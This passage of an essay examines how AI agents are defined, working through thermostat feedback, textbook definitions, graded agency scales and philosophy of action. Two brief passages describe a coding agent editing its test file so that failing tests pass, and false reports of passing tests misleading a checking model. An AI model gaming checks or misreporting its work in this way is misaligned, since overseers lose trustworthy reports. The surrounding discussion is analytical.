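I think Taylor's doubt can be answered for a thermostat. Anyone can open the case and read the dial, although this goes beyond the 1943 method, which ignores internal structure. An experimenter can also leave the case closed, cool the room by different amounts and record the temperature at which the heating stops each time. If it always stops at 20 degrees, then that is the reference value, regardless of who chose it.

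Another group of critics argued that a goal must originate in an agent to whom it belongs, and Nahas (2025) revives their argument in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology. A knife has a purpose only because somebody made it or uses it for something, and the thermostat's target of 20 degrees likewise comes from the resident. This is a strong objection to saying that the thermostat forms goals, but a weak one to saying that its behaviour is organised around 20 degrees, which may be all that a definition of an AI agent needs.

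Wimsatt's *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* lists Taylor and Israel Scheffler among the critics of the 1943 paper. Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raised two harder problems.

One problem is the missing goal-object. The 1943 definition requires a correlation with another object or event, but people look for things that don't exist. A prospector may spend years searching for gold in a hill that contains none. There is no gold for him to reach or receive signals from, yet gold is what he is looking for. The natural fix is to place the goal in the system's reference value. A thermostat in a tent in January may never bring the air to 20 degrees, but its set point is still 20. For the prospector, however, the equivalent of the set point would have to be a state that is about gold. This property of being about something is intentionality, and a method that examines only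 inputs and outputs does not account for it.

The other problem, multiple goals, is that the same behaviour can fit several final conditions. A torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a piece of steel and the loudest noise in the area. Experiments can help distinguish them. If the ship's crew drops a noisy decoy and the torpedo turns towards it, the noise was controlling the steering. But an experiment only separates possibilities that somebody thought to test, and its result may differ from the designers' goal, which was to sink ships.

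Both of Scheffler's problems defeat the definition as written. They mostly don't arise for a thermostat, because its reference value is a single number that anyone can read or test. Whether they arise for an AI agent depends on whether it contains anything comparable.

### Looking for the set point of a coding agent

Wimsatt complained that "feedback" had entered everyday vocabulary without enough critical attention. Descriptions of AI agents also use the word loosely. In the auth.ts run, the report of three failing tests was negative feedback only if something treated the failures as an error to reduce.

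Once the harness starts running a command, the model cannot influence it, much as the snake cannot correct its strike partway through. Any correction has to come in the next step.

The task text, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", is the most obvious candidate for a reference value because the harness supplies it again at every call. But the harness never compares it with anything. For the harness, the text is like a note reading "20 degrees" stuck to the wall beside a heater. If there is a comparison, it happens when the model processes the text and the test report together.

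An evaluator could look for signs of this from outside, as with a thermostat. After the model edits the file, the evaluator undoes the edit, so that the next report shows three failures again, and checks whether the model repairs the file a second time. The evaluator then repeats the run with the task "List the failing tests in auth.ts". If the model repairs the file again under the first task but makes no edit under the second, the task text is functioning partly as a set point. This check would not resolve Scheffler's second problem, because a system that steers towards a correct program and one that steers towards a clean test report could both pass it.

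The test suite is a better candidate in one respect, because it contains actual reference values and compares results against them. If a test requires error code 401 for an expired login and the program returns 200, the test compares the two codes and reports a failure. But the comparison doesn't determine which way to correct. If the user had asked for a new test that reproduces a known bug, the same failure would be the desired result and nothing would need repair. The direction comes from the task text, which also affects the model's output.

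Unlike a thermostat, which can't turn its own dial, an agent with permission to change auth.test.ts can remove the error by changing the expected status code to 200. The test suite is therefore a standard for the program only while something other than the agent keeps the suite fixed.

The remaining candidate is a state of the model, some internal representation of the result that steers each output. The model would have to rebuild this state from the context at every call. That wouldn't disqualify it, since the prospector may also forget the gold overnight and be reminded by the map on his table. But a log of the run records only the context and the outputs, so the existence of the state is an inference from them.

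Some harnesses make the comparison explicit. In Claude Code's goal command, a second model checks the condition. Of the loops described so far, this one is the most like a thermostat, and an engineer can locate each part. But a false report of passing tests would give the second model a false reading, just as the candle next to the sensor does to the thermostat.

### The goal as a term in a formula

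Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply control theory directly to agents in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They treat the harness as the controller of a feedback system, as part of an argument that benchmark scores often depend more on the harness than on the model. They call the model "open-loop" because the results of its outputs reach it only through what the harness puts into the next context.

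In a thermostat, the controller compares the reading with the set point and determines the correction. Zhang and colleagues' most elaborate harness does something like this, since it checks the work after each step, detects repeated actions and can restore an earlier state. Their minimal harness has none of these functions, and they describe it as open-loop. But it adds every earlier step to the context, including raw error messages, and the models that used it still solved just over half of the coding tasks. Any error correction in those runs came mostly from the model's output. The term "controller" therefore fits some harnesses but is misleading for a minimal one.

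Their definition of stability has the same structure as the thermostat's error. They write s<sub>t</sub> for the agent's state at step t, meaning the whole context and any stored memory, and Ω* for the set of "goal-consistent states". The distance from the state to that set is V, and a run is stable if V is not expected to grow from any step to the next:

```
V(s_t) = d(s_t, Ω*)
E[ V(s_{t+1}) | s_t ] ≤ V(s_t)    for all t
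```

The thermostat had a fixed target of 20, and subtraction gave its distance from that target. Here, someone has to supply both the target Ω* and the distance d for each task. Zhang and colleagues ask only for an "appropriate" distance, and they don't measure stability in their own experiment. As a practical substitute, they suggest that future evaluations measure the probability that a run gets from a detected fault back to a "task-advancing" state within a given number of steps, but an evaluator must already know the goal to identify such a state.

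Whether a run counts as stable can depend on how distance from the goal is measured. If distance is the number of failing tests in the latest report, the auth.ts run goes 3, 3, 0, which is consistent with stability. An agent that reread the same file forever would stay at 3 and also count as stable, because the condition rules out moving away from the goal but doesn't require getting closer. An agent that predictably broke two more tests while reorganising the code, then repaired everything, would go 3, 5, 0 and count as unstable. That same run could count as stable if distance were the number of repairs still to be made.

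This formula also doesn't directly measure success in the world. The state consists of the context and memory, so the files on the disk affect the distance only through the agent's records of them. If those records wrongly show that all tests pass, the distance may be zero while the program is still broken.

None of this requires the agent to represent Ω* internally. An evaluator can write the set down before the run, as with any success condition, and the mathematics is the same. But the formula does need Ω*, because without it there is no distance to measure. Similarly, a reading of 17 degrees is an error only relative to the temperature set on the dial.

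## Textbook definitions and attempts to narrow them

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot may have cameras and motors, while a program receives file contents and writes files. This standard textbook definition does not require an agent to have a goal, let alone to be some distance from one.

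Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour as a function that assigns an action to every possible sequence of the agent's perceptions. In one of their examples, a vacuum cleaner operates on two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. This rule describes the machine's behaviour completely without mentioning its purpose.

They introduce a goal only when they define a rational agent, which selects the action with the best expected score on a performance measure, given its knowledge and what it has perceived. The designer chooses the measure. The vacuum cleaner's rule is rational if the measure awards a point for each clean square at each moment, but irrational if it also deducts a point for every move, because the machine keeps shuttling between two clean squares. The machine behaves identically in both cases, so its rationality depends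 on a standard outside it.

By this definition, a pocket calculator is an agent that displays 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig accept this but say that calling a calculator an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. They intend the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth are just as inclusive in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook. They count a thermostat as an agent with an embedded preference for a pleasant temperature, although it arguably doesn't know this. They call an agent purposive if it prefers some states of the world and acts to reach them, and they group all other agents as "nature". But they describe an agent's purposiveness as a "modeling assumption". Someone modelling a drug search may treat the dog as purposive, while someone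 modelling a different situation may treat the same dog as part of the surroundings.

Such breadth does no harm in a theory, because an account of rational action holds for any system it is applied to. Applying it to a calculator wastes time but produces no error. Breadth becomes a problem when someone has to decide which systems count as agents. A company that must register its AI agents can't use a definition that includes its calculators. It also can't use one that depends on the modeller's purposes, because the company and the regulator may have different purposes.

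### Initiative and agendas

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term if researchers never discussed its meaning. They described a weak notion of agency, which they thought relatively uncontentious, and a stronger one.

Under the weak notion, an agent operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy), communicates with other agents or people (social ability), responds promptly to changes in its environment (reactivity) and shows "goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative" (pro-activeness). Under the stronger notion, people also think of the system, or build it, using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

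The stronger notion contains the mental concepts, but pro-activeness, which belongs to the weak notion, is hard to restate without mentioning goals. If it only meant acting without a prompt, a program that printed the date every morning would be taking the initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings imagine a digital assistant that receives an email accepting its user's conference paper and, without being asked, starts to look up travel options. The email triggered that step, so initiative can't depend on the absence of a trigger. The step counts as initiative because nobody requested it and it serves something the user presumably wants. An unrequested action that served no such purpose, such as ordering a garden hose the user didn't want, would be a malfunction.

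Later in the same article, they characterise an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that we can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is useless because we understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply, in mechanical terms. The test therefore excludes the switch, and presumably the thermostat. But it now relies on the concepts of belief and desire, and its result depends on what the person describing the system knows. An elaborate heating system could count as an agent for the resident but not for the engineer who wrote its code.

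Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. They pointed out that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, every program is an agent by the textbook definition. They defined an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses and acts on that environment over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later.

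Franklin and Graesser test their definition on a payroll program. It doesn't qualify as an agent because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, as they admit, and so does a bacterium. Neither reason for excluding the payroll program involves an agenda, the part of the definition that sounds most like intention.

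Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, wrote that an agent's agenda comes from drives built in by design or evolution. A thermostat has a single hardwired drive, to keep the temperature within a range. For simple agents, he added, a statement of the drive describes a straightforward causal mechanism. "Agenda" could then be replaced with "causal mechanism", but this would exclude very little, because a payroll program also has a causal mechanism that turns hours into wages. Franklin held that the payroll program's user acts and the program is an instrument, like a carpenter's hammer. A resident could say the same about a thermostat. The clear difference between the thermostat and the payroll program is that the thermostat's output changes its next reading.

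The coding agent that repaired auth.ts is a borderline case here. Its edits changed the next test report, so it affected what it sensed later. But after four steps it stopped and waited for the user, much as the payroll program does.

### Bent's minimum requirements

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) argues that the word is now too ambiguous to be useful. For example, Bent compares two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trains agents by trial and error on tasks such as hide and seek. Benchmarks for agents also test different supposed components of agency without defining an agent, so it is unclear what their scores have in common.

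As a remedy, Bent proposes three minimum requirements. Each contains a word that might presuppose a mind.

| Requirement | What it is meant to exclude | Suspect word | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact: actions that meaningfully and persistently alter the environment | Basic chatbots | "Meaningfully" | "Measurably" |
| Goal-directed behaviour: pursuit of objectives through multi-step planning and execution | Purely reactive systems | "Planning" | None that is easy |
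| State awareness: a lasting representation of the environment that influences decisions | Models that process each input independently | "Awareness" | "A stored record" |

The requirement that an agent change its environment doesn't depend on a goal, but it is hard to apply. A research assistant that reads 40 web pages and writes a report changes none of them. If the report counts as a change to the environment, a chatbot's answer might count too.

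The requirement of "state awareness" is clearer when worded as "a stored record." A language model doesn't meet this requirement by itself, but it does when combined with a harness, because the harness stores the context.

Goal-directed behaviour causes the most difficulty. Bent allows objectives that somebody specifies from outside, so a written task would be enough. But Bent also requires goals to adapt to the environment rather than stay fixed. Taken literally, this is a strange condition, because a coding agent that must make three tests pass has a fixed target, and its user wouldn't want it to choose an easier one. A robot vacuum cleaner, which Bent counts as an agent, also has just one objective, but it adapts how it moves around and when it recharges. The requirement probably applies to how an agent pursues its goals rather than to the goals themselves.

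The remaining criterion is "planning", which also most clearly excludes a thermostat. The fixed script described earlier, which tries repairs from a prepared list until the tests pass, alters files, stores its place in the list and takes many steps towards an objective. If it isn't an agent, the reason must be that its programmer did the planning. Bent says that language models with tools may qualify if, among other things, their goal-directed behaviour goes "beyond simple pattern matching". This is a claim about what happens inside the model, and Bent offers no test for it, though the paper calls for measurable standards. Bent had hoped to avoid this kind of question by writing about "agenticness" instead of "agency", because "agency" suggests a capacity to act intentionally.

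A system that meets all three requirements is then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. The robot vacuum cleaner is rated threshold for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It is rated intermediate for autonomy and, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, for temporal coherence. It is weakest on learning, because it can't improve with experience. Under this scheme, an agent therefore needs goals but doesn't need to learn.

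In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent kept the five dimensions but changed some of their content. They also built a public online resource, the Agent Compendium, that matches the dimensions with existing metrics and benchmarks. In 2025, temporal coherence meant consistent operation over time through state awareness and memory. The 2026 survey defines it as logical consistency across memory, context and intent, which adds a mental term, "intent", that the earlier definition did without.

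The survey also lists reactive systems among the common kinds of agent. These follow condition-action rules and have no internal representation of their environment. Bent's minimum requirements would exclude them because they are purely reactive and also because they lack a representation.

### Scoring purpose

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, evaluators need a way to score it. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose the Functional Intentionality Test. They are legal researchers who want to know who is responsible when harm results from a chain of actions that no person specified. By "intentionality" they mean something closer to intention than to "aboutness", the word's sense in philosophy.

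The test has five dimensions. Purpose is how far behaviour stays organised around a stable objective, and foresight is how well the system anticipates consequences. Volition covers subtasks that the system starts without a specific instruction. Temporal commitment is persistence over time and through interruptions, and coherence is how well the system's actions and explanations fit together. Evaluators score each from 0 to 4 and take the average:

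```
FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

Level 0:  below 1.0
Level 1:  1.0 to below 2.0
Level 2:  2.0 to below 3.0
Level 3:  3.0 to below 3.6
Level 4:  3.6 and above
```

Systems at higher levels need more human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari describe a hypothetical system that drafts contracts and revises them without direct instruction. They estimate its score at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve its key clauses.

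Under equal weighting, a system with no purpose could still reach level 3, because full marks for everything else would give it 16/5, or 3.2. A system with full marks for purpose and zeros elsewhere would score 0.8 and stay at level 0. Few real systems would have either profile, but the composite score could mislead readers interested in purpose, and the purpose score alone would tell them more. Its five levels are as follows, with a coding agent as an example.

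| Level | Description | What a coding agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | No goal representation; purely reactive | Respond to the latest error message, whatever the task |
| P1 | Can restate a goal but is unstable or easily redirected | Announce a repair, then follow an unrelated comment in the file |
| P2 | Maintains a goal in one context or over a short horizon | Complete a four-step repair |
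| P3 | Maintains a goal despite distractors or moderate disturbance | Return to the repair after an unrelated program crashes |
| P4 | Forms robust, persistent policies that generalise across contexts | Do the same in unfamiliar projects with other tools |

Evaluators assign a level by checking whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous, resists adversarial attempts to redirect it and acts consistently over several turns. A system that adopts whichever goal appeared most recently gets a lower score. But if the user says midway through a task, "Leave that and update the documentation", a good coding agent should adopt the new goal. Evaluators therefore have to know whose instructions the system should follow before they mark a change of goal as a failure.

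The lowest level, P0, raises a different problem because it is defined by the absence of an internal goal representation, while the test uses only observable behaviour. A thermostat returns the room to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, which looks like P3, but it is also purely reactive, which is P0. The scale assumes that persistence and representation increase together, which isn't true of a thermostat.

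An engineer could also raise a coding agent's purpose score by making the harness repeat the task text in every request, without changing the model, so Chiappetta and Mahari's scores describe the model and harness together. They would presumably welcome this example, since they regard intentionality as a product of design choices such as memory and planning depth. They suggest that developers reduce memory to limit temporal commitment.

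### Whether the test measures intention

Chiappetta and Mahari explicitly define intentionality as a behavioural profile. Stanford Law School's project page, *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, also describes the test as reconceptualising intentionality as a property of behaviour. The test therefore measures intentionality in this redefined sense.

*The Phantom Agent*, an article on artificial intentionality and legal responsibility, offers a legal argument for doing this. It holds that the law infers intent, imputes it and sometimes treats a fiction as intent, to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been a simple report on someone's inner states. If so, a regulator could reasonably infer intent from a machine's conduct for the same purposes.

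But inferring intent from conduct is different from equating the two. A court may correctly find that a man bought poison but wrongly infer that he meant to kill his wife, when he bought it for the rats in his cellar. If intent were only a pattern of conduct, a court might still get the intent wrong by overlooking some of the conduct, but not if it got all of the conduct right.

Checking a measure of intention also requires an independent way to establish when a machine has an intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that no theory of intention for AI agents is universally accepted. Their own account relates an agent's intention to its reasons for choosing a decision. Chiappetta and Mahari call their test a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and want future studies to check whether different raters give similar scores. Agreement would make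 the test more reliable, but raters could agree on how persistent a system is and still disagree about whether it intends anything.

This may not matter much for decisions about oversight, because a system that works for days, starts its own subtasks and resists disturbance needs close supervision whether or not it has intentions. A regulator could rename the result a persistence score and keep every threshold. The new name would lose the connection with legal intent, but nobody has yet shown that the scores support that connection.

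### A goal outside the agent

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey published in June, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) keep the goal in their definition of an agent, but as something that conditions a particular run, not as an internal component of the agent. They define an agent as a system that organises five operations around a task objective: perception, maintenance of state, reasoning and decision-making, action, and adaptation to feedback. They say its defining property is a "goal-conditioned loop" with its environment.

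Their description of how engineers build such an agent is consistent with this. They divide the harness into six parts:

- an observation interface
- a context manager
- a control loop
- an action interface
- a store for state and artifacts
- a layer for verification and governance

None of these is a goal, so the goal has to arrive as part of what the system receives.

An evaluator can test for such a loop in the same way as for a set point, by changing the task text and checking whether the system then moves towards what the new text describes. The test doesn't require attributing intention to the system, but people must have written down the goals.

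This definition may also avoid a problem with adding a success condition to the engineers' version, which was that a system would stop being an agent when its user deleted the request. One can read Guo and colleagues as defining an agent by what it does when it receives an objective. A system could then be an agent even while it has no objective, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in tea.

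They exclude single model calls, static retrieval systems and fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. A thermostat does revise its behaviour when the reading changes, so whether it is an agent depends largely on what counts as "reasoning and decision-making". Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, describes a thermostat agent that "decides" (the quotation marks are his) whether the temperature matches the set point. If comparing two numbers is deciding, the thermostat comes close to qualifying. But Botti also writes that a system is agentic in the strict sense only if it can act autonomously with intention, and few people would say that of a thermostat.

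### Whether degrees help

Botti's paper contains both sides of a dilemma that recurs in these definitions. If sensing and acting are enough, thermostats are agents. Authors who want a narrower definition usually also require initiative, an agenda, planning or a task objective. These requirements either refer to a goal or exclude little once restated as plain mechanisms.

A graded definition seems to avoid the need to exclude the thermostat, because it can give the thermostat a low score instead. Two research groups could also compare their systems without agreeing on the threshold for counting as an agent. Bent urges researchers to state which dimensions they address and to what degree, which would be useful whatever one thinks about goals.

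The grades still need a standard, however. If we removed goal-directed behaviour from Bent's five dimensions, learning would still mean getting better at something, and autonomy would still include recovery from errors, which are errors only by some standard. Even the measures for environmental interaction depend on a task. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives a system +1 for the optimal use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. Recognising misuse requires knowing what the tool was supposed to achieve.

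A random generator in a coding harness would score extremely well if we graded only what needs no such standard, such as the number of files changed, the number of steps without human help and the share of steps that the model's output determines. It would change a great many files, never ask for help and determine every step.

A measure from research on navigation shows what grading can achieve. Lassiter and Bent give the formula for success weighted by path length, where S<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the system reaches the goal in trial i and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the length of the shortest route, p<sub>i</sub> is the length of the route it took and N is the number of trials:

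```
SPL = (1/N) × Σ S_i × ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)
```

If the shortest route is 10 metres and a robot arrives after 20, it scores 0.5. If it wanders for 100 metres and happens to arrive, it scores 0.1. The measure distinguishes directed movement from lucky wandering without any claim about what is inside the robot, because the goal is a location chosen by the experimenter. A yes-or-no definition could also use an external goal, since it is the goal rather than the grading that avoids attributing an intention. But a score based on an external goal can miss a direction that the system already has. For example, a robot that always drives straight to the kitchen scores zero if the experimenter has marked the bedroom.

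## Agents without mental states, and the objection that action implies intention

A definition can exclude an ordinary thermostat without mentioning a goal. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets three conditions for being an agent. Interactivity means responding to a stimulus by changing state. Autonomy means being able to change state without a stimulus. Adaptability means being able to change the transition rules that determine how one state follows another. A thermostat is interactive, but its state changes only when the reading does, and it always follows the same rule. To qualify, it would have to do something like revise its own criteria for switching on the heating.

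None of these conditions mentions a belief, a desire or an intention. Floridi and Sanders wanted to discuss the good and harm that software, animals and organisations can do without first settling whether any of them has a mind, and they called this "mind-less morality". They imagine a human and a machine caring for patients in a hospital, both responding to patients and revising their procedures with experience. One kills a patient and the other cures another, but an observer who records only their behaviour can't tell which carer is the human. They count both as moral agents. They think intentions matter only afterwards, when people ask who is responsible.

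### An agent at one level and a mechanism at another

Floridi and Sanders apply their conditions at a stated level of abstraction, the set of features an observer records. Their best example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two, and after a win, with four.

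Suppose a box holds two beads for the centre square and two for a corner, so Menace picks the centre half the time. If it plays the centre and wins, five of the box's seven beads are then for the centre, and the chance of picking it again rises to 71%. If it loses, one of the three remaining beads is for the centre, and the chance falls to 33%. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Someone who sees only the boards and results of a long tournament will find that Menace meets all three conditions. It responds to its opponent, its choices vary without any visible cause, and its way of playing changes with experience, so at this level it is an agent. Someone who can also see the boxes and the operator's manual will find that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead from the right box and updating the boxes after the game. Only the numbers of beads change, and they are part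 of the machine's state. At this level Menace isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

The two observers agree about every move but give different answers. Floridi and Sanders accept this but deny that all answers are equally good, because people can compare levels by how informative they are or how much they explain. An opponent has good reason to choose the tournament level, since the manual wouldn't help much during a game.

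The same thing happens with a coding agent. Suppose a user tells it once to indent with tabs, and it does so for the rest of the session. To the user, the way it turns requests into edits has changed. To an engineer who can read the whole context, the instruction about tabs is part of the input, and the trained model is the same as before. By Floridi and Sanders's conditions, the system is therefore an agent as the user sees it, but not as the engineer does.

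Floridi and Sanders's definition does avoid goals, but this makes it broad. If Michie's operator misread the manual and added beads after every loss, Menace would learn to lose, and it would be just as much an agent, because adaptability requires only that its rules change, not that it improve. They also discuss a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure under it. The paint counts as an agent for an observer who can see the vibrations but doesn't know how the paint works. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet the conditions too. If so, we can't use the conditions to decide whether the agent is the octopus or each of its limbs.

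Floridi later put more weight on success. As List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Floridi suggested in 2023 that current AI systems are best viewed as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. In his view, engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. For example, a chess program can win without knowing what a bishop is. This seems right about chess, but acting "successfully" requires a standard of success, which the 2004 conditions did not require.

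### The objection from the theory of action

Philosophers of action have a more basic objection, which is that action implies intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and the standard conception explains action in terms of what the agent does intentionally. This conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description.

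Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. On their view, this is one event with three descriptions. It is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light", but not under "alerting a burglar". The event is an action because it is intentional under at least one description. A sneeze isn't intentional under any description, so it isn't an action.

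The objection to a definition of AI agents then runs as follows:

1. A system is an agent only if it performs actions.
2. An event is an action only if it is intentional under some description.
3. An event is intentional under a description only if whoever performs it has a suitable intention.
4. Therefore, anyone who calls a system an agent has already attributed an intention to it.

What they have attributed depends on what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that to have an intention is to have a matching desire and belief. The woman wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Many philosophers of action now side with Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs because they play their own part in long-term planning. I may want to visit both Rome and Oslo in May,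 but once I intend to visit Rome, I stop looking at flights to Oslo. The objection works with either account, although Bratman's makes it harder for a machine to count as having intentions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that "action" changes its meaning from one premise to another. Floridi and Sanders don't use the word in their three conditions, but they describe moral agents as entities that can perform actions for good or evil, and engineers use the word constantly.

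### Frankfurt's spider

In 1978 Harry Frankfurt argued against the claim that every action is intentional under some description. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. Frankfurt contrasted this with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings he has tied to them. Only the first spider is doing something, yet few people would credit either with an intention.

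Frankfurt called the difference guidance. A creature guides a movement if it can correct the movement when something interferes. A driver coasting downhill may leave the pedals and the wheel alone, but she is still guiding the car if she is ready to steer when it drifts.

*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as an alternative to causal theories, on which a movement is an action because the right mental state caused it. Those theories have trouble with cases where the right mental state causes a movement by accident. Davidson, who held a causal theory, imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Frankfurt, who explains action in terms of guidance, can say that the climber had lost control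 of his hand.

Frankfurt's spider may not be an example of action without intention. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of lecture notes on his argument, questions whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and cites research on spider cognition. If spiders have simple intentions, Frankfurt needs a simpler animal. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, gives a more general reason not to start from intention, which is that philosophers who take intentional human action as their model find it difficult to give positive accounts of more elementary agency. This difficulty counts against building intention into the definition of every agent, though it doesn't prove that a spider acts without intending anything.

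Frankfurt's idea of guidance fits a coding agent rather well, since an agent that redoes an edit after an evaluator undoes it has corrected for interference. But Frankfurt also required the guidance to come from the creature itself. He didn't count the adjustment of a person's pupils to light as something the person does. A harness that automatically restores a deleted file may be more like the pupil than the spider, and nobody has said how to distinguish the two cases in software. Correction also has to be towards something, so Frankfurt's reply allows action without intention but still requires the action to be directed at something.

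### "Action" as a technical term

Programmers can reply more briefly that "action" in computing is a technical term for an output that changes the environment. Physicists likewise use "work" in a technical sense when they say that gravity does work on a falling stone. On this view, the theory of human action is irrelevant to a tool call.

One can test this by putting the longer phrase into a definition. Willison reported that Mistral's agents are autonomous systems that can plan, use tools and take actions to achieve specific goals. Replacing "take actions" with "produce outputs that change the environment" makes the definition clumsy and slightly wrong. In the auth.ts run, the request to read two files changed neither of them, yet engineers call reading a file an action. "Outputs that the harness carries out" fits their usage better.

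With that correction, the substitution works and keeps everything a programmer needs. But the definition still contains the words "to achieve". A falling branch can change its environment, but it doesn't do so to achieve anything. If Mistral's definition presupposes a purpose, the presupposition comes from "plan" and "to achieve", not from the word challenged by the objection from the theory of action.

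The substitution works less well in Floridi and Sanders's account of morality. They say that an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and morally evil if some action violates it. The longer version replaces "actions" with "outputs that change the environment". Suppose the threshold is the maximum safe dose of a drug. Both versions give the same result for a program that controls a drug pump. But suppose a nurse stumbles against the pump and knocks the dial past the limit. The longer version makes her morally evil, even though stumbling is something that happened to her and not an action in the ordinary sense.

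Floridi and Sanders could answer that the nurse is a source of harm without being responsible for it, because they separate the two. That answer is reasonable for the pump's software but hard to accept for the nurse, because the ordinary sense of "action" excludes accidents and the technical sense doesn't. The technical sense is therefore safe in a definition meant only for software, but it becomes risky when the definition also covers people or when somebody uses it to assign blame.

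### A standard that belongs to the system

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to explain action and agency together. They complain that most definitions of an agent rely on intuitive notions such as sensing, action and goal, and they insist that a definition of either action or agency should not presuppose the other. They start from the living cell.

Under this definition, a system must meet three conditions to be an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane (individuality). It must be an active source of its exchanges with the environment (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate those exchanges according to a norm of its own (normativity).

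The asymmetry is difficult to pin down, because physical influence runs both ways. A diver and someone who slips off the same cliff fall in much the same way, and gravity does most of the work in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues locate the difference in the moment before the fall, and write it like this:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S),    p in Q
```

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. Q stands for all the conditions that affect how the two influence each other, and p for the conditions that the system can alter during an interval T. The first two lines treat the system and the environment alike, but the third applies only to the system. When the diver pushes off, a change in her muscles (S) replaces the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall (p), whereas the person who slips makes no such change.

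Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the process benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
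| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A norm in this sense is a standard that the system can fail to meet. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, for example, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The bacterium can fail without having any intention or any idea of sugar. The standard is the bacterium's own because its chemistry determines what it must take in to keep going, and it falls apart if it fails for long enough. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that an observer's judgement of whether the behaviour is adequate isn't enough to establish such a norm.

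This is the best evidence so far that a goal needn't be an intention, but it is less useful for classifying software. When a coding agent leaves three tests failing, it has failed by the user's standard, but the model and the harness go on existing as before. The same problem applies to robots. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts hold together and its designer finds its behaviour useful.

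They don't restrict agency to living things, since other networks of processes might sustain themselves in a similar way. For example, a program might have to earn the rent for its own servers or lose them, so its success would affect whether it kept running. But its files wouldn't decay if it stopped working, as a cell would, and someone else would have set the requirement to pay, so it's doubtful that the norm would be its own.

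In a later article, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) writes that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. By this account, when a room with a thermostat settles at 20 degrees, that temperature is probably only an equilibrium rather than a goal.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

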